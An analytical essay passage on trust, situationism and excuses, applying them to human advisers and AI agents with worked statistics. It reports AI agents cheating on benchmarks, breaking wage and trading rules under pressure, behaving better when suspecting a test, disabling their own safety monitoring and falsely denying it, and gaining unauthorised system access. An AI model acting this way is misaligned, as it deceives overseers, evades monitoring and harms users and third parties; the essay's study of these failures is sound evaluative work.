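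His example for the last step is Seth, who has promised Ingrid not to eat the macaroons she is saving for her dinner guests. If Ingrid buys ice cream on the way home in case he eats them, she doesn't trust him. She could also expect Seth to succeed without trusting him. Suppose you think your babysitter would neglect your child if her friends visited, but her friends live in a distant country. You can predict that the child will be safe, but D'Cruz denies that you trust the babysitter. In *From Trust to Trustworthiness*, Jones observes that we manage the risk from a river by building embankments, whereas we can count on people to respond to the fact that we are counting on them. D'Cruz's situationist couldn't count on anyone in this way and would have to manage the risk from people instead.

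Doris said that his view required only modest changes to ordinary ethics, because we can still praise a courageous act without believing in courage as a trait. D'Cruz replies that this doesn't work for trustworthiness. Someone can unexpectedly do one courageous thing, but it makes little sense to call a single act trustworthy unless the person is reliable. He adds that hedging can make people less reliable, since those who know you have a backup plan feel less need to do what you're counting on them to do. He acknowledges that none of this shows situationism is false, although he thinks the evidence for it is weak.

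The philosopher Maria Merritt offers situationists a way to keep something like character. She argues that people can reliably act well as long as those around them expect and support it. A client could then trust an adviser who works at a firm with decent managers and realistic sales targets. D'Cruz objects that we can't count on the adviser once the support disappears, and that we would have to credit the firm with the adviser's good conduct.

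Situational pressure seems hard to separate fully from a person's disposition, because people partly choose their surroundings. If an adviser turns down a job with aggressive sales targets because she knows how they would affect her behavior, most clients would trust her more. Hawley similarly expects trustworthy people to be careful about taking on commitments.

The second step of D'Cruz's argument is also weaker than it looks. It depends on trivial influences that nobody could foresee, like the dime, and the evidence for the dime's effect is particularly poor. There is better evidence for the effects of hurry and orders from a superior, and a client can ask about both. D'Cruz anticipates this reply and says that we can't always avoid known pressures, and that situationists who could list them would have given up much of what makes their view distinctive. He may be right, but the distinctiveness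 of situationism doesn't matter to a client who wants to know when to trust her adviser.

In *Situationism and trait-eliciting situations*, Piovarchy (2023) questions whether the experiments test character at all. Stress, ambiguity and unfamiliar surroundings can temporarily stop people from recognising moral reasons or acting on them. A person may therefore have a trait but be temporarily unable to show it, just as a sprinter with cramp is still a fast runner. This explanation fits Milgram's volunteers quite well, since they were in a strange laboratory with a scientist telling them to go on, but it fits the dime experiment badly because failing to find a dime isn't stressful.

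Piovarchy's point does more to defend the adviser's character than to help her client. If being in a hurry is enough to stop her from being honest, and she is in a hurry most afternoons, the client gains little from knowing that her underlying character is honest. To support the claim that stress blocked the trait, we would want to see her behave well once the stress had passed, for example by ringing the client that evening to correct her advice.

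### When pressure excuses

Pressure can cause a failure without excusing it. Jones's excuse, that the person had a more compelling reason, might apply to an adviser with hungry children, but it doesn't apply to somebody who walked past an injured man near a noisy lawnmower. The noise may explain why they walked past, but nobody would offer it as a reason for doing so.

The late seminarians are harder to judge because people were counting on them to give a talk, and Darley and Batson thought conflict explained their behaviour better than callousness did. Even so, an audience that waits ten minutes loses much less than a sick man whom nobody helps. If a student noticed that the man was ill, the talk was a reason to hurry on, but not a strong enough one.

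Some excuses don't involve reasons. D'Cruz points out that parents would be indignant if their babysitter neglected their child to entertain friends, but not if she had an aneurysm. If stress can block a trait as Piovarchy describes, severe stress might excuse someone as the aneurysm does, though perhaps only partly. An adviser who panics the first time a manager threatens her has a better excuse than one who knows the threats come every quarter and hasn't prepared for them.

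### Varying the situation and varying the agent

We can separate pressure from disposition by comparing the same agent across situations and different agents in the same situation. Suppose a tester runs two AI models many times on the same task, sometimes with plenty of time and sometimes under a tight deadline, and counts how often each model breaks a rule in each condition.

| | Failures in calm runs | Failures in pressed runs | Difference |
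|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 2% | 40% | 38 points |
| Model B | 30% | 35% | 5 points |

If the runs that fail when calm would also fail under pressure, the deadline accounts for 38 of every 40 of A's failures in pressed runs (95%), but only 5 of every 35 of B's (about 14%). Longer deadlines would prevent nearly all of A's failures, whereas B would need retraining. A tester who looked only at the pressed runs would miss this difference and think the models were similar, with A slightly worse.

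Which model fails less overall depends on how common pressure is. If a share *p* of runs have a tight deadline, A fails in 2 + 38*p* per cent of runs and B in 30 + 5*p* per cent. These rates are equal when *p* = 28/33, so A is safer unless more than about 85 per cent of its runs have a tight deadline.

We can't attribute all of A's failures to the deadline without comparing A with other models. If most of them also fail in about 40% of the runs with a deadline, the task is probably too demanding, but if most stay at 2%, A also has a disposition to give way under pressure. A may also behave reliably under moderate pressure and fail only under extreme pressure, so it is worth testing more than two levels.

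Small differences take many runs to detect. With 100 runs in each cell of the table, the margin of error on B's 5-point increase is about 13 points either way, so the deadline may have had no effect on B. Reliably detecting a 5-point increase would take around 1,400 runs per cell.

Nobody can replay a human adviser's morning without the pressure, but the same figures suggest what to look for in her record. Suppose she is equally likely to be like A or B. A failure on a calm day makes B 15 times as likely as A (30/2). A failure under pressure favours A by only 40 to 35, which is very weak evidence. A client therefore learns more from how the adviser behaved on calm days and how her colleagues behaved under the same manager.

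### AI agents under pressure

Testers have to choose which pressures to apply. *Why Agents Compromise Safety Under Pressure* (2026) sorts them into scarce resources, friction in the environment and social inducement. For instance, an agent with too few steps left to finish its safety checks has to skip them or fail the task.

Ling, Han and Wang (2026), in *When Helpful Agents Cause Financial Harm*, made both comparisons at once. They gave eight language models simulated jobs lasting thirty periods, with a performance target that became harder to meet every ten periods. In one job, the model set wages. By the last phase, the model's cost target was 2,200 yuan, below the legal minimum wage of 2,320. In another, the model managed investments and eventually couldn't reach its target without breaking a trading rule. In matched control runs, the target never changed, and no model broke either rule.

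| Model | Illegal wages in the last phase | Rule-breaking trades in the last phase |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0% | 100% |
| GLM-5 | 0% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0% | 45% |
| o3-mini | 47% | 93% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 67% | 97% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 67% | 100% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 70% | 77% |
| Qwen3-Max | 100% | 60% |

The controls show that the harder targets caused the violations. But the models also differed under the same target, so pressure can't be the whole explanation. These differences didn't carry over neatly between jobs. GPT-5.4 never paid an illegal wage but always made illegal trades, while Qwen3-Max did worst on wages and second best on trading. This pattern looks like Doris's local traits. The percentages come from only three repetitions of each job. The experiment also doesn't separate pressure from incentive, because a performance target is both.

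Ling and colleagues also ran one-off tests, in which all eight models refused every explicit request to exceed a limit on risky investments. When the models had a return target and nobody asked them to exceed the limit, two of them did so in over 90% of cases. A tester who made only explicit requests would have concluded that these two models always respected the limit.

Instructions can protect a model from pressure. In *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (2026), an employee's appeal to urgency pushed rule-following towards zero in every model tested when the model had no protective instruction. When given what the paper calls an anti-adversarial mandate, Qwen 3.5 Flash followed the rule every time. GPT-OSS-120B nearly always resisted the other tactics but still gave way to urgency, complying 63% of the time when there was no fine for breaking the rule. The mandate seems to steady a model's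 behaviour in roughly the way Merritt thinks other people's expectations steady ours.

### Cheating across agents and tasks

*CheatBench* (Phan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) is a larger comparison of nine AI agents on ten kinds of task. Most of the tasks call for honest work but contain a clue that leads to a hidden answer. Finding the clue doesn't count as cheating, but reading the answer does. Average cheating rates ranged from 11% for Claude Opus 5.5 to 78% for Grok 4.7.

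These averages hide large differences between tasks. Opus 5.5 cheated in 62% of the mathematical research tasks and in none of the writing tasks. GPT-6 Astra always cheated at tedious calculations but never in a drawing competition. We analyzed the published rates, leaving out sycophancy, which the researchers scored on a different scale. Differences between agents account for about 37% of the variation, and differences between kinds of task for 24%. The other 39% comes from particular combinations of agent and task, and includes chance. So the agents do have general tendencies to cheat, but an agent's average is a poor guide to what it will do on a given task.

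Phan and colleagues also varied the situation by adding "Don't cheat!" to the instructions. This cut GPT-6 Astra's average score from 47% to 3%, but Gemini 3.8 Flash's only from 75% to 59%. Astra therefore resembles model A, and Gemini resembles model B. Astra may not have realised that reading the answer was forbidden, which would make its earlier cheating partly an incapacity. In a separate chess test, the researchers changed one sentence to ask about playing "other players" instead of the best chess programs. Over twenty games in each condition, Astra's cheating fell from 90% to 15% of games, and Claude Fable 5.1's fell from 30% to none.

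An agent consists of a model and a harness, the software that gives the model its tools, and the same model can cheat at very different rates in different harnesses. Muse Spark 1.3 cheated in 42% of runs on average with its developer's harness and in 97% with a general-purpose one. A low cheating rate can also reflect a lack of ability rather than honesty. Two older models cheated less partly because they found fewer of the clues, though they also acted on fewer of the clues they did find.

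The AI security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. The tracker tests 20 models in the same 25 scenarios and reports how often each model cheats on average. The scenarios cover 11 environments, and Gray Swan ran each variant five times (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* (Fakti.bg) reports rates from 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash, with Claude Opus 5.5 at 4.1% and Grok 4.7 at 50.9%.

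A gap that large can't come from the scenarios, since every model faced the same ones. CheatBench is further evidence of a disposition, because Opus 5.5 also did well there, while Grok 4.7 and Gemini 3.8 Flash did badly. But an average can't show how a model responds to pressure. A model with a 4% rate might cheat occasionally in every scenario, or cheat every time in one of the 25 scenarios and never in the others. The second kind of model would be much easier to use safely if we knew which scenario it was.

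Other tests have found much smaller differences between models. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran models through cybersecurity tasks 475 times each. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* gives cheating rates of 14.1% for GPT-5.4, 11.4% for GPT-5.5, 12.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 9.1% for Claude 4.7 Opus. The differences between the three GPT models could easily be chance. Similar rates across agents suggest that the situation is the cause, but agents trained in similar ways may also share a disposition to cheat. CyberScoop reports that the institute's researchers blame training techniques. Comparing existing models can't separate the two explanations if their developers all used much the same methods.

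Gray Swan also thinks that models often learn to cheat in training. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* quotes its warning that cheating on minor tasks suggests worse trouble when more is at stake. Gray Swan is inferring that a stable habit will also be consistent across situations, which needs separate evidence. The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie* describes Anthropic research that provides some evidence. A model that had learned to cheat on programming tasks also began to deceive and to sabotage work, although nobody had trained it to. After further training, it behaved well in conversation but still misbehaved when programming.

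### Two incidents at OpenAI

In October 2026 OpenAI described two cases in which its agents treated routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. One of the agents then falsely denied doing so. The company said this might be "benign" over-persistence but that it had no satisfying explanation, according to an ABC News report that month, *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*.

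Over-persistence would also be a disposition, since an agent that pushes past every obstacle will do so in many situations. It is more benign than hostility to oversight because it isn't directed at monitoring in particular. Researchers could test for the difference by giving the same agent similar tasks and varying whether the monitoring gets in the way. An over-persistent agent should leave the monitoring alone when it doesn't obstruct the task. They could then put other agents in the original situation to see whether the instructions would have misled most of them. The false denial is harder to explain by persistence, unless the agent was still trying to protect its work. Two incidents are too few to establish which explanation is right.

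### When an agent suspects a test

All these comparisons assume that an agent behaves in a test as it would elsewhere, but an agent that recognises a test may behave unusually well. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, reports the effect of adding one line to a task, telling the agent that the task was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs without the line and 7% with it. The older Fable 5.1 barely changed, going from 57% to 53%. The author calls these results, from a couple of days' work, very tentative.

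Agents may suspect they are being tested without being told. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026), AISI reported that in 96% of cases, an early version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation. Considering the possibility is not the same as believing it, but the effect on a test could be large. A hypothetical model might cheat in 7% of runs when it suspects a test and in 34% when it doesn't. If it suspects a test in 96% of runs, the tester will see cheating in about 8% of them, since 0.96 × 7 + 0.04 × 34 ≈ 8. Users whose tasks didn't look like tests would see cheating in 34% of runs, about four times as often.

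Agents that suspect they are being tested don't always behave better. In CheatBench, agents cheated in 75% of the runs where they voiced a suspicion that someone was testing their honesty, and in 62% of the other runs. That doesn't show that suspicion encourages cheating, because an agent that has found the bait has more reason to be suspicious and more opportunity to cheat. An agent might also cheat more freely in a test because it thinks nothing real is at stake.

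Testers can treat a model's suspicion that it is being tested like any other pressure and vary it deliberately, as peralice did. If the cheating rate hardly changes, the result is easier to apply outside the test. Fable 5.1 did worse than its successor, but its result is easier to apply because it cheated in more than half of its runs whether or not anyone had mentioned a benchmark.

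## How far each cause should lower trust

Finding out why an assistant failed takes time, and a user may wonder whether it is worth the trouble. On Gambetta's theory, she only needs to know how likely an assistant is to fail, so she should trust two assistants equally if they fail equally often, whatever the causes.

### Two assistants with the same record

Suppose assistants A and B have each failed in 5% of their past tasks. A fails half the time on rare languages, which made up 10% of its tasks. B fails a quarter of the time when its developer stands to earn a commission, which happened in 20% of its tasks. Neither fails otherwise. A user has a new job for one of them, with no rare languages but a commission at stake in 80% of the tasks.

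| | Failure rate in past tasks | Expected failure rate in the new job |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant A | 10% × 50% = 5% | 0% × 50% = 0% |
| Assistant B | 20% × 25% = 5% | 80% × 25% = 20% |

If the user looks only at the overall record, she will expect both to fail 5% of the time, which slightly overestimates A's failure rate and greatly underestimates B's. In a job with many rare languages and no commissions, she would instead underestimate A's failure rate and overestimate B's. A is the safer choice whenever the share of tasks in rare languages is less than half the share with a commission.

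A short record makes these predictions much less precise. If each assistant had done only 100 tasks, B would have failed in 5 of the 20 with a commission, and its true failure rate on such tasks could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 49%. Its expected rate in the new job would be between about 7% and 39%. A would have done 90 tasks in common languages without a failure, so its true rate on those is probably below about 3%, and it still looks like the better choice.

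The diagnosis also helps the user decide what to check. In 1,000 tasks like the old ones, B would fail about 50 times. Checking 200 tasks at random would catch about 10 of these failures, whereas checking the 200 tasks with a commission would catch them all.

Someone who thinks only the probability of failure matters can accept all this. On their view, the user needs to know how likely an assistant is to fail in the job she is considering, not its average failure rate over past jobs, and the cause matters only as evidence about that likelihood. If A and B were both 20% likely to fail in the new job, and their failures would harm her equally, she would have no reason to rely on one more than the other. This seems right for a single decision about whether to use an assistant.

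The cause still matters for predicting and fixing failures. B's failure rate could rise if its developer negotiated a larger commission, but A's difficulty with rare languages doesn't depend on whether anyone profits from its errors. More training data might help A but wouldn't remove B's commission. Knowing how likely B is to fail also isn't enough to decide whether its developer owes users an apology.

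### How far distrust should spread

Often the new job is too unlike the old one for any such calculation, and the user has to judge how much a failure in one domain counts against an agent in another. D'Cruz thinks this depends on why the user distrusts the agent. You might distrust someone with your wiring but not with your plumbing. But if you distrust him, rather than just having no opinion of him, he has probably offered to do the wiring and you have turned him down. You may suspect that he doesn't know his limits, in which case you can't rely on him to tell you whether he is good at plumbing.

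Distrust spreads further if you think he makes such offers recklessly. It spreads furthest if he is reckless because he doesn't care what happens to you, rather than out of bravado. Someone indifferent or hostile to you is a risk in most of your dealings with them. Even then, D'Cruz allows that you might reasonably rely on him for some tasks at work.

Some philosophers doubt that distrust has such boundaries. D'Cruz reports that Domenicucci and Holton think we simply distrust a person, rather than distrusting them to do a particular thing. D'Cruz sees some truth in this, but suggests that we distrust people within domains, though less narrowly than we trust them. The electrician example supports this suggestion, because you can refuse to let him touch the wiring without suspecting that he'll steal from you.

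Distrust based on an incentive should extend to everything the incentive could affect. If commissions distort B's advice about funds, the user should also be wary of its advice about hotels that pay commission, even if it has never recommended a bad one. She has little reason to doubt its translations. But B's developer accepted the commissions and let them affect the advice, so distrust of the developer should extend to its other products. Pressure is similar, because an adviser who gives in to threats about sales might also give in to threats about something else.

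An assistant that answers every question in the same confident tone is like the overconfident electrician. If A warned users that it was weak in a certain language, they could avoid it for that language and trust it with the rest. But if it sounds equally confident in every language, users who can't tell which languages it translates poorly should be careful with all those they can't read.

It is harder to say how much an AI agent's cheating on one kind of task should lower trust in it on other kinds. Claude Opus 5.5's cheating in CheatBench depended heavily on the kind of task, so distrusting it on all of them would be excessive. But the model in Anthropic's research went from cheating at programming to other misconduct. Testing the agent on the new kind of task is safer than assuming either pattern.

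### Excuses and exemptions

In *Freedom and Resentment* (1962), the philosopher P. F. Strawson argued that we resent people for the ill will or indifference their actions show. He distinguished two ways of persuading us not to resent someone, which later philosophers called excuses and exemptions. An excuse, such as "he didn't know" or "he had no alternative", denies that this action showed ill will. We can still resent the same person for other things. An exemption, such as "he's only a child", implies that resentment is the wrong response to this agent, at least for now. Strawson thought we then take an "objective attitude" and see the agent as someone to manage, treat or train.

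Excuses and exemptions both reduce blame, but they can have different effects on reliance. Suppose an adviser gets a fee wrong because the fund company printed the wrong figure. She has an excuse, and her client can go on trusting her. If she gets it wrong because she has undiagnosed dementia, she is exempt from blame, but her client should find another adviser immediately.

Pressure can provide an excuse or a temporary exemption. Strawson counted having no alternative as an excuse, but he grouped great strain with the conditions that make us suspend resentment for a time. An adviser who gives in to one serious threat may have an excuse. If months of threats have left her unable to think clearly, she is closer to being temporarily exempt, and her client should wait until she recovers.

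On Ryan's view, AI systems are permanently exempt because they aren't moral agents. But something like an excuse could still apply, if unusual circumstances explain a failure and we shouldn't expect it elsewhere. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during tests. Claude had been told it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected it to the open internet. In a letter to Congress, Anthropic said that the misconfiguration, rather than misaligned goals, best explained the incidents. It later walked the letter back, according to a list of criticisms by Nathan Calvin reproduced in thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*.

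The letter's excuse was, in effect, that Claude didn't know the systems were real. This is a good excuse if Claude went ahead only because it believed they were simulated, but a poor one if it noticed signs that they were real and carried on. All four incidents happened in tests built by the same outside partner, which suggests that the circumstances mattered. Anthropic also searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious, but a model with a bad disposition could pass that search too if few of the transcripts gave it an opportunity to misbehave. It would be more informative to know how often Claude stopped when it had accidental access to a real system.

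Excusing Claude doesn't excuse the people who set up the tests. Anthropic also missed one of the four incidents in its first search, which covered about 141,000 transcripts. That is some reason to doubt its competence at finding such incidents.

The causes also call for different emotions. D'Cruz expects people to feel resentment at ill will, wariness about incompetence, and a tinge of moral disgust when they doubt someone's integrity. A client might feel this disgust towards an adviser who sold her advice for a commission, but some sympathy for one whose manager threatened her. These emotions are a poor guide to how much to rely on someone, because a kind surgeon who can't operate is more dangerous than a callous one who can, even though she should provoke less anger.

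### Making someone more trustworthy

Jones derives two strategies for promoting trustworthiness from her definition of it. One is to strengthen people's reasons to be trustworthy by creating more of the conditions that make them respond to someone's dependence on them. In *From Trust to Trustworthiness*, she gives the example of designing institutions that encourage people to be conscientious in their jobs. The other is to remove competing reasons, so that people who already want to meet others' expectations do so more often.

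Paying an adviser a flat fee removes a competing reason, which could be enough if the adviser is almost trustworthy in Jones's sense. An indifferent adviser needs stronger reasons, which are harder to provide. When staff are under pressure, removing competing reasons and strengthening good ones can both help, because a firm can forbid managers to threaten staff and encourage the professional pride that helps staff resist.

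Neither strategy teaches people skills they lack, such as how to read a fee schedule. For incapacity, Jones points to certification boards and watchdogs, which can help people gain competence, recognize its limits and signal it to others. Honest friends can also help with self-knowledge.

If competing reasons are removed, nobody has to work out who is untrustworthy. D'Cruz describes how liberal thinkers such as Locke and Madison looked for arrangements that would reduce the risk of governments abusing their citizens. A rule against commissions similarly covers both honest and greedy advisers. But such rules can make people behave well without making them trustworthy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that, beyond some point, the more we monitor and constrain people, the less we trust them.

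People sometimes trust someone in the hope of making them trustworthy, which philosophers call therapeutic trust. The encyclopedia's example is parents who lend teenagers the family car while believing that they may well abuse the trust. This can make sense in a long relationship when the parents can afford the likely damage. It makes little sense with an AI assistant, because the user usually can't retrain it and has no reason to expect that her trust will improve it.

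### What to do about each cause

Psychologists have tested whether apologies and explanations repair trust, but what evidence ought to restore trust is a separate question. The table gives a person or an AI system a starting point. When causes combine, more than one row applies.

| Cause | What to stop relying on the agent for | Remedy | Evidence that should restore trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incapacity, with the limits admitted | The tasks it can't do | Training, better tools or someone else for those tasks | Success on new examples of those tasks |
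| Incapacity, with the limits unknown or hidden | Those tasks, and its own account of what it can do | As above, with independent certification and penalties for confident errors | Success on new examples, and a record of declining tasks that it would have failed |
| Incentive | Anything the reward could affect, including in new domains | Remove the reward, or get advice from someone who doesn't receive it | Good conduct while the reward is available, or proof that it has gone and no longer affects the advice |
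| Situational pressure | Tasks under similar pressure | Longer deadlines, protection from threats or practice in resisting them | Good conduct under the same pressure, or proof that the pressure has gone |
| Disposition | Anything where a failure would be costly or hard to detect | Retraining or replacement, with close monitoring until then | A long good record in varied situations, including some where the agent didn't expect anyone to check |

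Evidence that an agent has improved has to come from the conditions in which it used to fail. If retraining had no effect on A, it would still fail half its tasks in rare languages, and the chance of five successes in a row would be only about 3%. B fails less often, so it would need eleven successes in a row with a commission at stake to provide similar evidence. A thousand successes without a commission would not be evidence of improvement, because B never failed at those tasks. Ruling out a disposition that causes failure in 1% of tasks takes about 300 successes in a row by the same standard. Even these successes are weaker evidence if the agent behaves better when it suspects a test.

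### Low risk because of limited ability

Incapacity usually lowers trust, but it can also be reassuring, because a system that can't do serious harm is safe in that respect whatever its disposition. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) relied partly on this idea to argue that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models was low. It claimed that the models were unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, roughly the ability to do serious harm without getting caught. It also claimed that severe, undetected misalignment across all of a model's behaviour was very unlikely, and that safeguards would probably limit the harm from other kinds of misalignment.

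In October, METR published a review of this argument, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers' best guess was also that the risk was low as of July, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They gave less weight to safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Their review was fairly brief and relied entirely on the company's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review but made no redactions.

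Jurkovic and colleagues didn't conclude that the models were misaligned. D'Cruz describes a similar position in judging people. If you discover that someone with an excellent record had no feasible alternative to being reliable, you lose the basis for your good opinion of them, but you needn't start to distrust them or even stop relying on them. Similarly, if a model has never caused a catastrophe because it couldn't, we can learn little from its record about what it would do if it could.

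This kind of assurance lapses as models become more capable. Suppose, for illustration, that a model has a 10% chance of attempting something catastrophic, and that an attempt has a 1% chance of succeeding. The risk is 0.1%. If a more capable successor were equally likely to make an attempt but had a 50% chance of succeeding, the risk would rise to 5%. If we had good evidence that the chance of an attempt was only 0.1%, the risk from the successor would be 0.05%. Evidence about disposition would therefore remain useful as ability grew, provided that the disposition stayed the same. Anthropic's report lists as a limitation that both capabilities and propensities might change suddenly with scale.

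METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) based its judgement partly on the limited capabilities of Claude Opus 4. By February 2026, such limits were harder to demonstrate, because Claude Opus 4.6 did so well on most tests of autonomy that they could no longer show what it couldn't do. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* considered whether this model could cause a catastrophe by automating research. Anthropic had concluded that the risk was very low, mainly on the basis of a survey of 16 staff, but METR didn't think it had adequately supported this conclusion.

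Since then, ability has grown quickly. METR estimates that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models have risen about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* The August report covered models up to 15 July, including an internal one called Model 2. By October, Anthropic had trained two more, Model 3 and Model 4. In its November *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed an early-warning threshold for automating research.

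A system's limited ability to do harm can still be a good reason to use it, and for now may be easier to show than a good disposition. But a company that relies on limited ability should say in advance which test results would show that it no longer holds, and should look for better evidence about its models' dispositions before a new model produces those results.

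## Measuring whether users' trust matches what a system can do

A company can publish excellent evidence about its assistant without knowing whether users trust the assistant more or less than the evidence justifies. To find out, researchers have to measure users' trust as well as what the system can do. They usually start with plain inaccuracy, meaning errors that benefit nobody.

### Asking users how much they trust a system

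The simplest method is a questionnaire. Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, showed 418 adults in the UK an AI system's assessments of 15 skin lesions. Each assessment included a melanoma score, a score for the prediction's reliability, and a map of the areas that influenced the prediction. Participants used sliders to rate how much they trusted each prediction, how trustworthy it was and how accurate it was. They also answered 30 questions about their trust in the system as a whole.

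Slider ratings of trust had a correlation of 0.93 with ratings of trustworthiness and 0.87 with ratings of accuracy. Participants may not have distinguished these ideas, or may have seen no need to, since they knew of little besides inaccuracy that could make a lesion classifier fail them. A bonus for good estimates of accuracy may also have encouraged them to equate trust with accuracy. Whatever the reason, researchers can't tell from a low rating whether a user thinks a system is incapable or biased. They can learn more by asking separate questions about ability, benevolence and integrity.

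It is also unclear what to compare a trust score with. The 30 questions gave an average of 0.73 on a scale from 0 to 1, but that doesn't mean users expect 73% of the system's answers to be right. Ding, Herbaut and Salinesi (2026) had a similar problem in *CRiDiT* with a chatbot they built to test trust calibration. Their software estimates the user's trust and the chatbot's trustworthiness throughout a conversation, and subtracts one from the other. They set the chatbot's starting score at 0.925, its language model's result on a broad test of knowledge. The 15 users' starting scores, taken from a questionnaire, averaged 0.658.

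Before the conversation began, the software therefore classified every user as trusting the chatbot too little. But the users were about to give it tasks in hiring, finance or law. A general knowledge score is weak evidence of how well it would do those tasks, so some users may have been right to be cautious. Ding and colleagues also acknowledge that their scoring made people who worried about privacy look more trusting.

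### Watching whether users take advice

Researchers can watch what people do instead of interpreting a slider. But behaviour can mislead too, because people may rely on something they don't trust, as the customers in Baier's shop did. A user may also accept advice only because she had already reached the same answer. *Do Students Rely on AI?* (2025) explains that researchers can deal with this by recording the user's first answer, whether the advice is correct and whether the user follows it. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) adds that researchers who know people's own predictions can work out how well an ideal combination of human and AI would have done.

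Appropriate reliance means following advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) calls accepting wrong advice over-reliance, and rejecting right advice under-reliance. Max Schemmer and colleagues proposed measuring appropriate reliance with two rates:

- *Relative AI reliance* is how often the user switches to the AI's answer when she was wrong and the AI is right.
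- *Relative self-reliance* is how often she keeps her own answer when she was right and the AI is wrong.

Suppose a user answers 100 questions, sees the AI's answer to each, and then gives a final answer.

| Before the advice | Cases | What the user does | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| User wrong, AI right | 40 | Switches in 30 | Relative AI reliance: 30/40 = 75% |
| User right, AI wrong | 20 | Keeps her answer in 8 | Relative self-reliance: 8/20 = 40% |
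| Both right | 40 | Keeps her answer in all 40 | Neither |

She would have scored 60% alone, and the AI would have scored 80%. Together they scored 30 + 8 + 40 = 78%, so she would have done slightly better by accepting every AI answer. If she had always known which of them was right, she would have scored 100%.

Her relative AI reliance is 75%, but she also switches in 12 of the 20 cases where the AI is wrong, which is 60%. Good advice is therefore only 15 percentage points more likely to persuade her than bad advice. If she had switched at random, the rates at which she accepts good advice and rejects bad advice would add up to about 100%. They add up to 115% (75% plus 40%), and with so few cases even that could be luck. Researchers who reported only her relative AI reliance might mistake gullibility for good judgement.

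Researchers can calculate the rates separately for different kinds of error, since the overall rates don't show why the AI was wrong. Suppose 10 of the AI's 20 wrong answers favoured a sponsor, and the user kept her own answer in only 1 of those cases but in 7 of the other 10. Her relative self-reliance would be 40% overall, but only 10% when the AI's wrong answer favoured the sponsor.

Asking people for a first answer may also change their behavior. Ventura and colleagues cite a finding by Zana Buçinca and colleagues that people overrelied on AI less often when they had to commit to an answer before seeing its advice. Experiments that record a first answer may therefore make people look more careful than they are when they simply ask a chatbot.

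### When trust is right only on average

In *Trust in Automation* (2004), John Lee and Katrina See distinguished three properties of trust in a system. *Calibration* is the overall match between a user's trust and what the system can do. *Resolution* is how finely trust varies with the system's capability, so it is poor if a large drop in capability barely changes the user's trust. *Specificity* is how far trust is tied to a particular part of the system, or responds to changes in its capability over time.

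A user can be well calibrated on average and still have poor resolution. Suppose an assistant answers 100 questions about money, 20 of them about products its sponsor sells. The user gives every answer an 85% chance of being correct.

| Questions | Number | Right answers | User's trust | Mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 80 | 76 (95%) | 85% | 10 points too low |
| Sponsored | 20 | 9 (45%) | 85% | 40 points too high |
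| All | 100 | 85 (85%) | 85% | None |

Her trust exactly matches the assistant's overall accuracy, but she overtrusts it by 40 points on the questions where it is biased.

Expected calibration error, a common measure, would not detect the problem. Researchers calculate it by grouping answers by the user's confidence, finding the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and averaging the gaps, weighted by group size. This user gave every answer the same rating, so there is only one group, and its gap is zero.

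Researchers can measure resolution with the *area under the curve*, or AUC. This is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. An AUC of 1 means the user rates every right answer above every wrong one, and 0.5 is no better than chance. This user scores 0.5. If she learned to rate ordinary answers at 95% and sponsored ones at 45%, her AUC would rise to about 0.81 and her calibration error would stay at zero.

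A low AUC shows that a user can't tell good answers from bad ones, but it doesn't show that a sponsor is involved. The same figures would result if the 20 questions were harder. Researchers must know about the sponsorship to check whether the errors favour the sponsor.

### What people think language models know

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) used both statistics to study plain inaccuracy. In the first experiment, 122 Americans each saw 40 questions with a language model's answer and explanation, and estimated the probability that the answer was right. Most participants lacked expert knowledge of the topics. The researchers also calculated each model's confidence, which participants couldn't see, from the probabilities it assigned to possible answers.

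| Model | Type of question | AUC of participants' ratings | AUC of the model's confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | Multiple choice | 0.59 | 0.75 |
| PaLM2 | Multiple choice | 0.60 | 0.75 |
| GPT-4o mini | Short-answer trivia | 0.59 | 0.78 |

Participants were only slightly better than chance at recognising wrong answers. Those who rated their own knowledge of a topic highly did no better than the others. On the multiple-choice questions, participants also tended to overestimate the models' accuracy.

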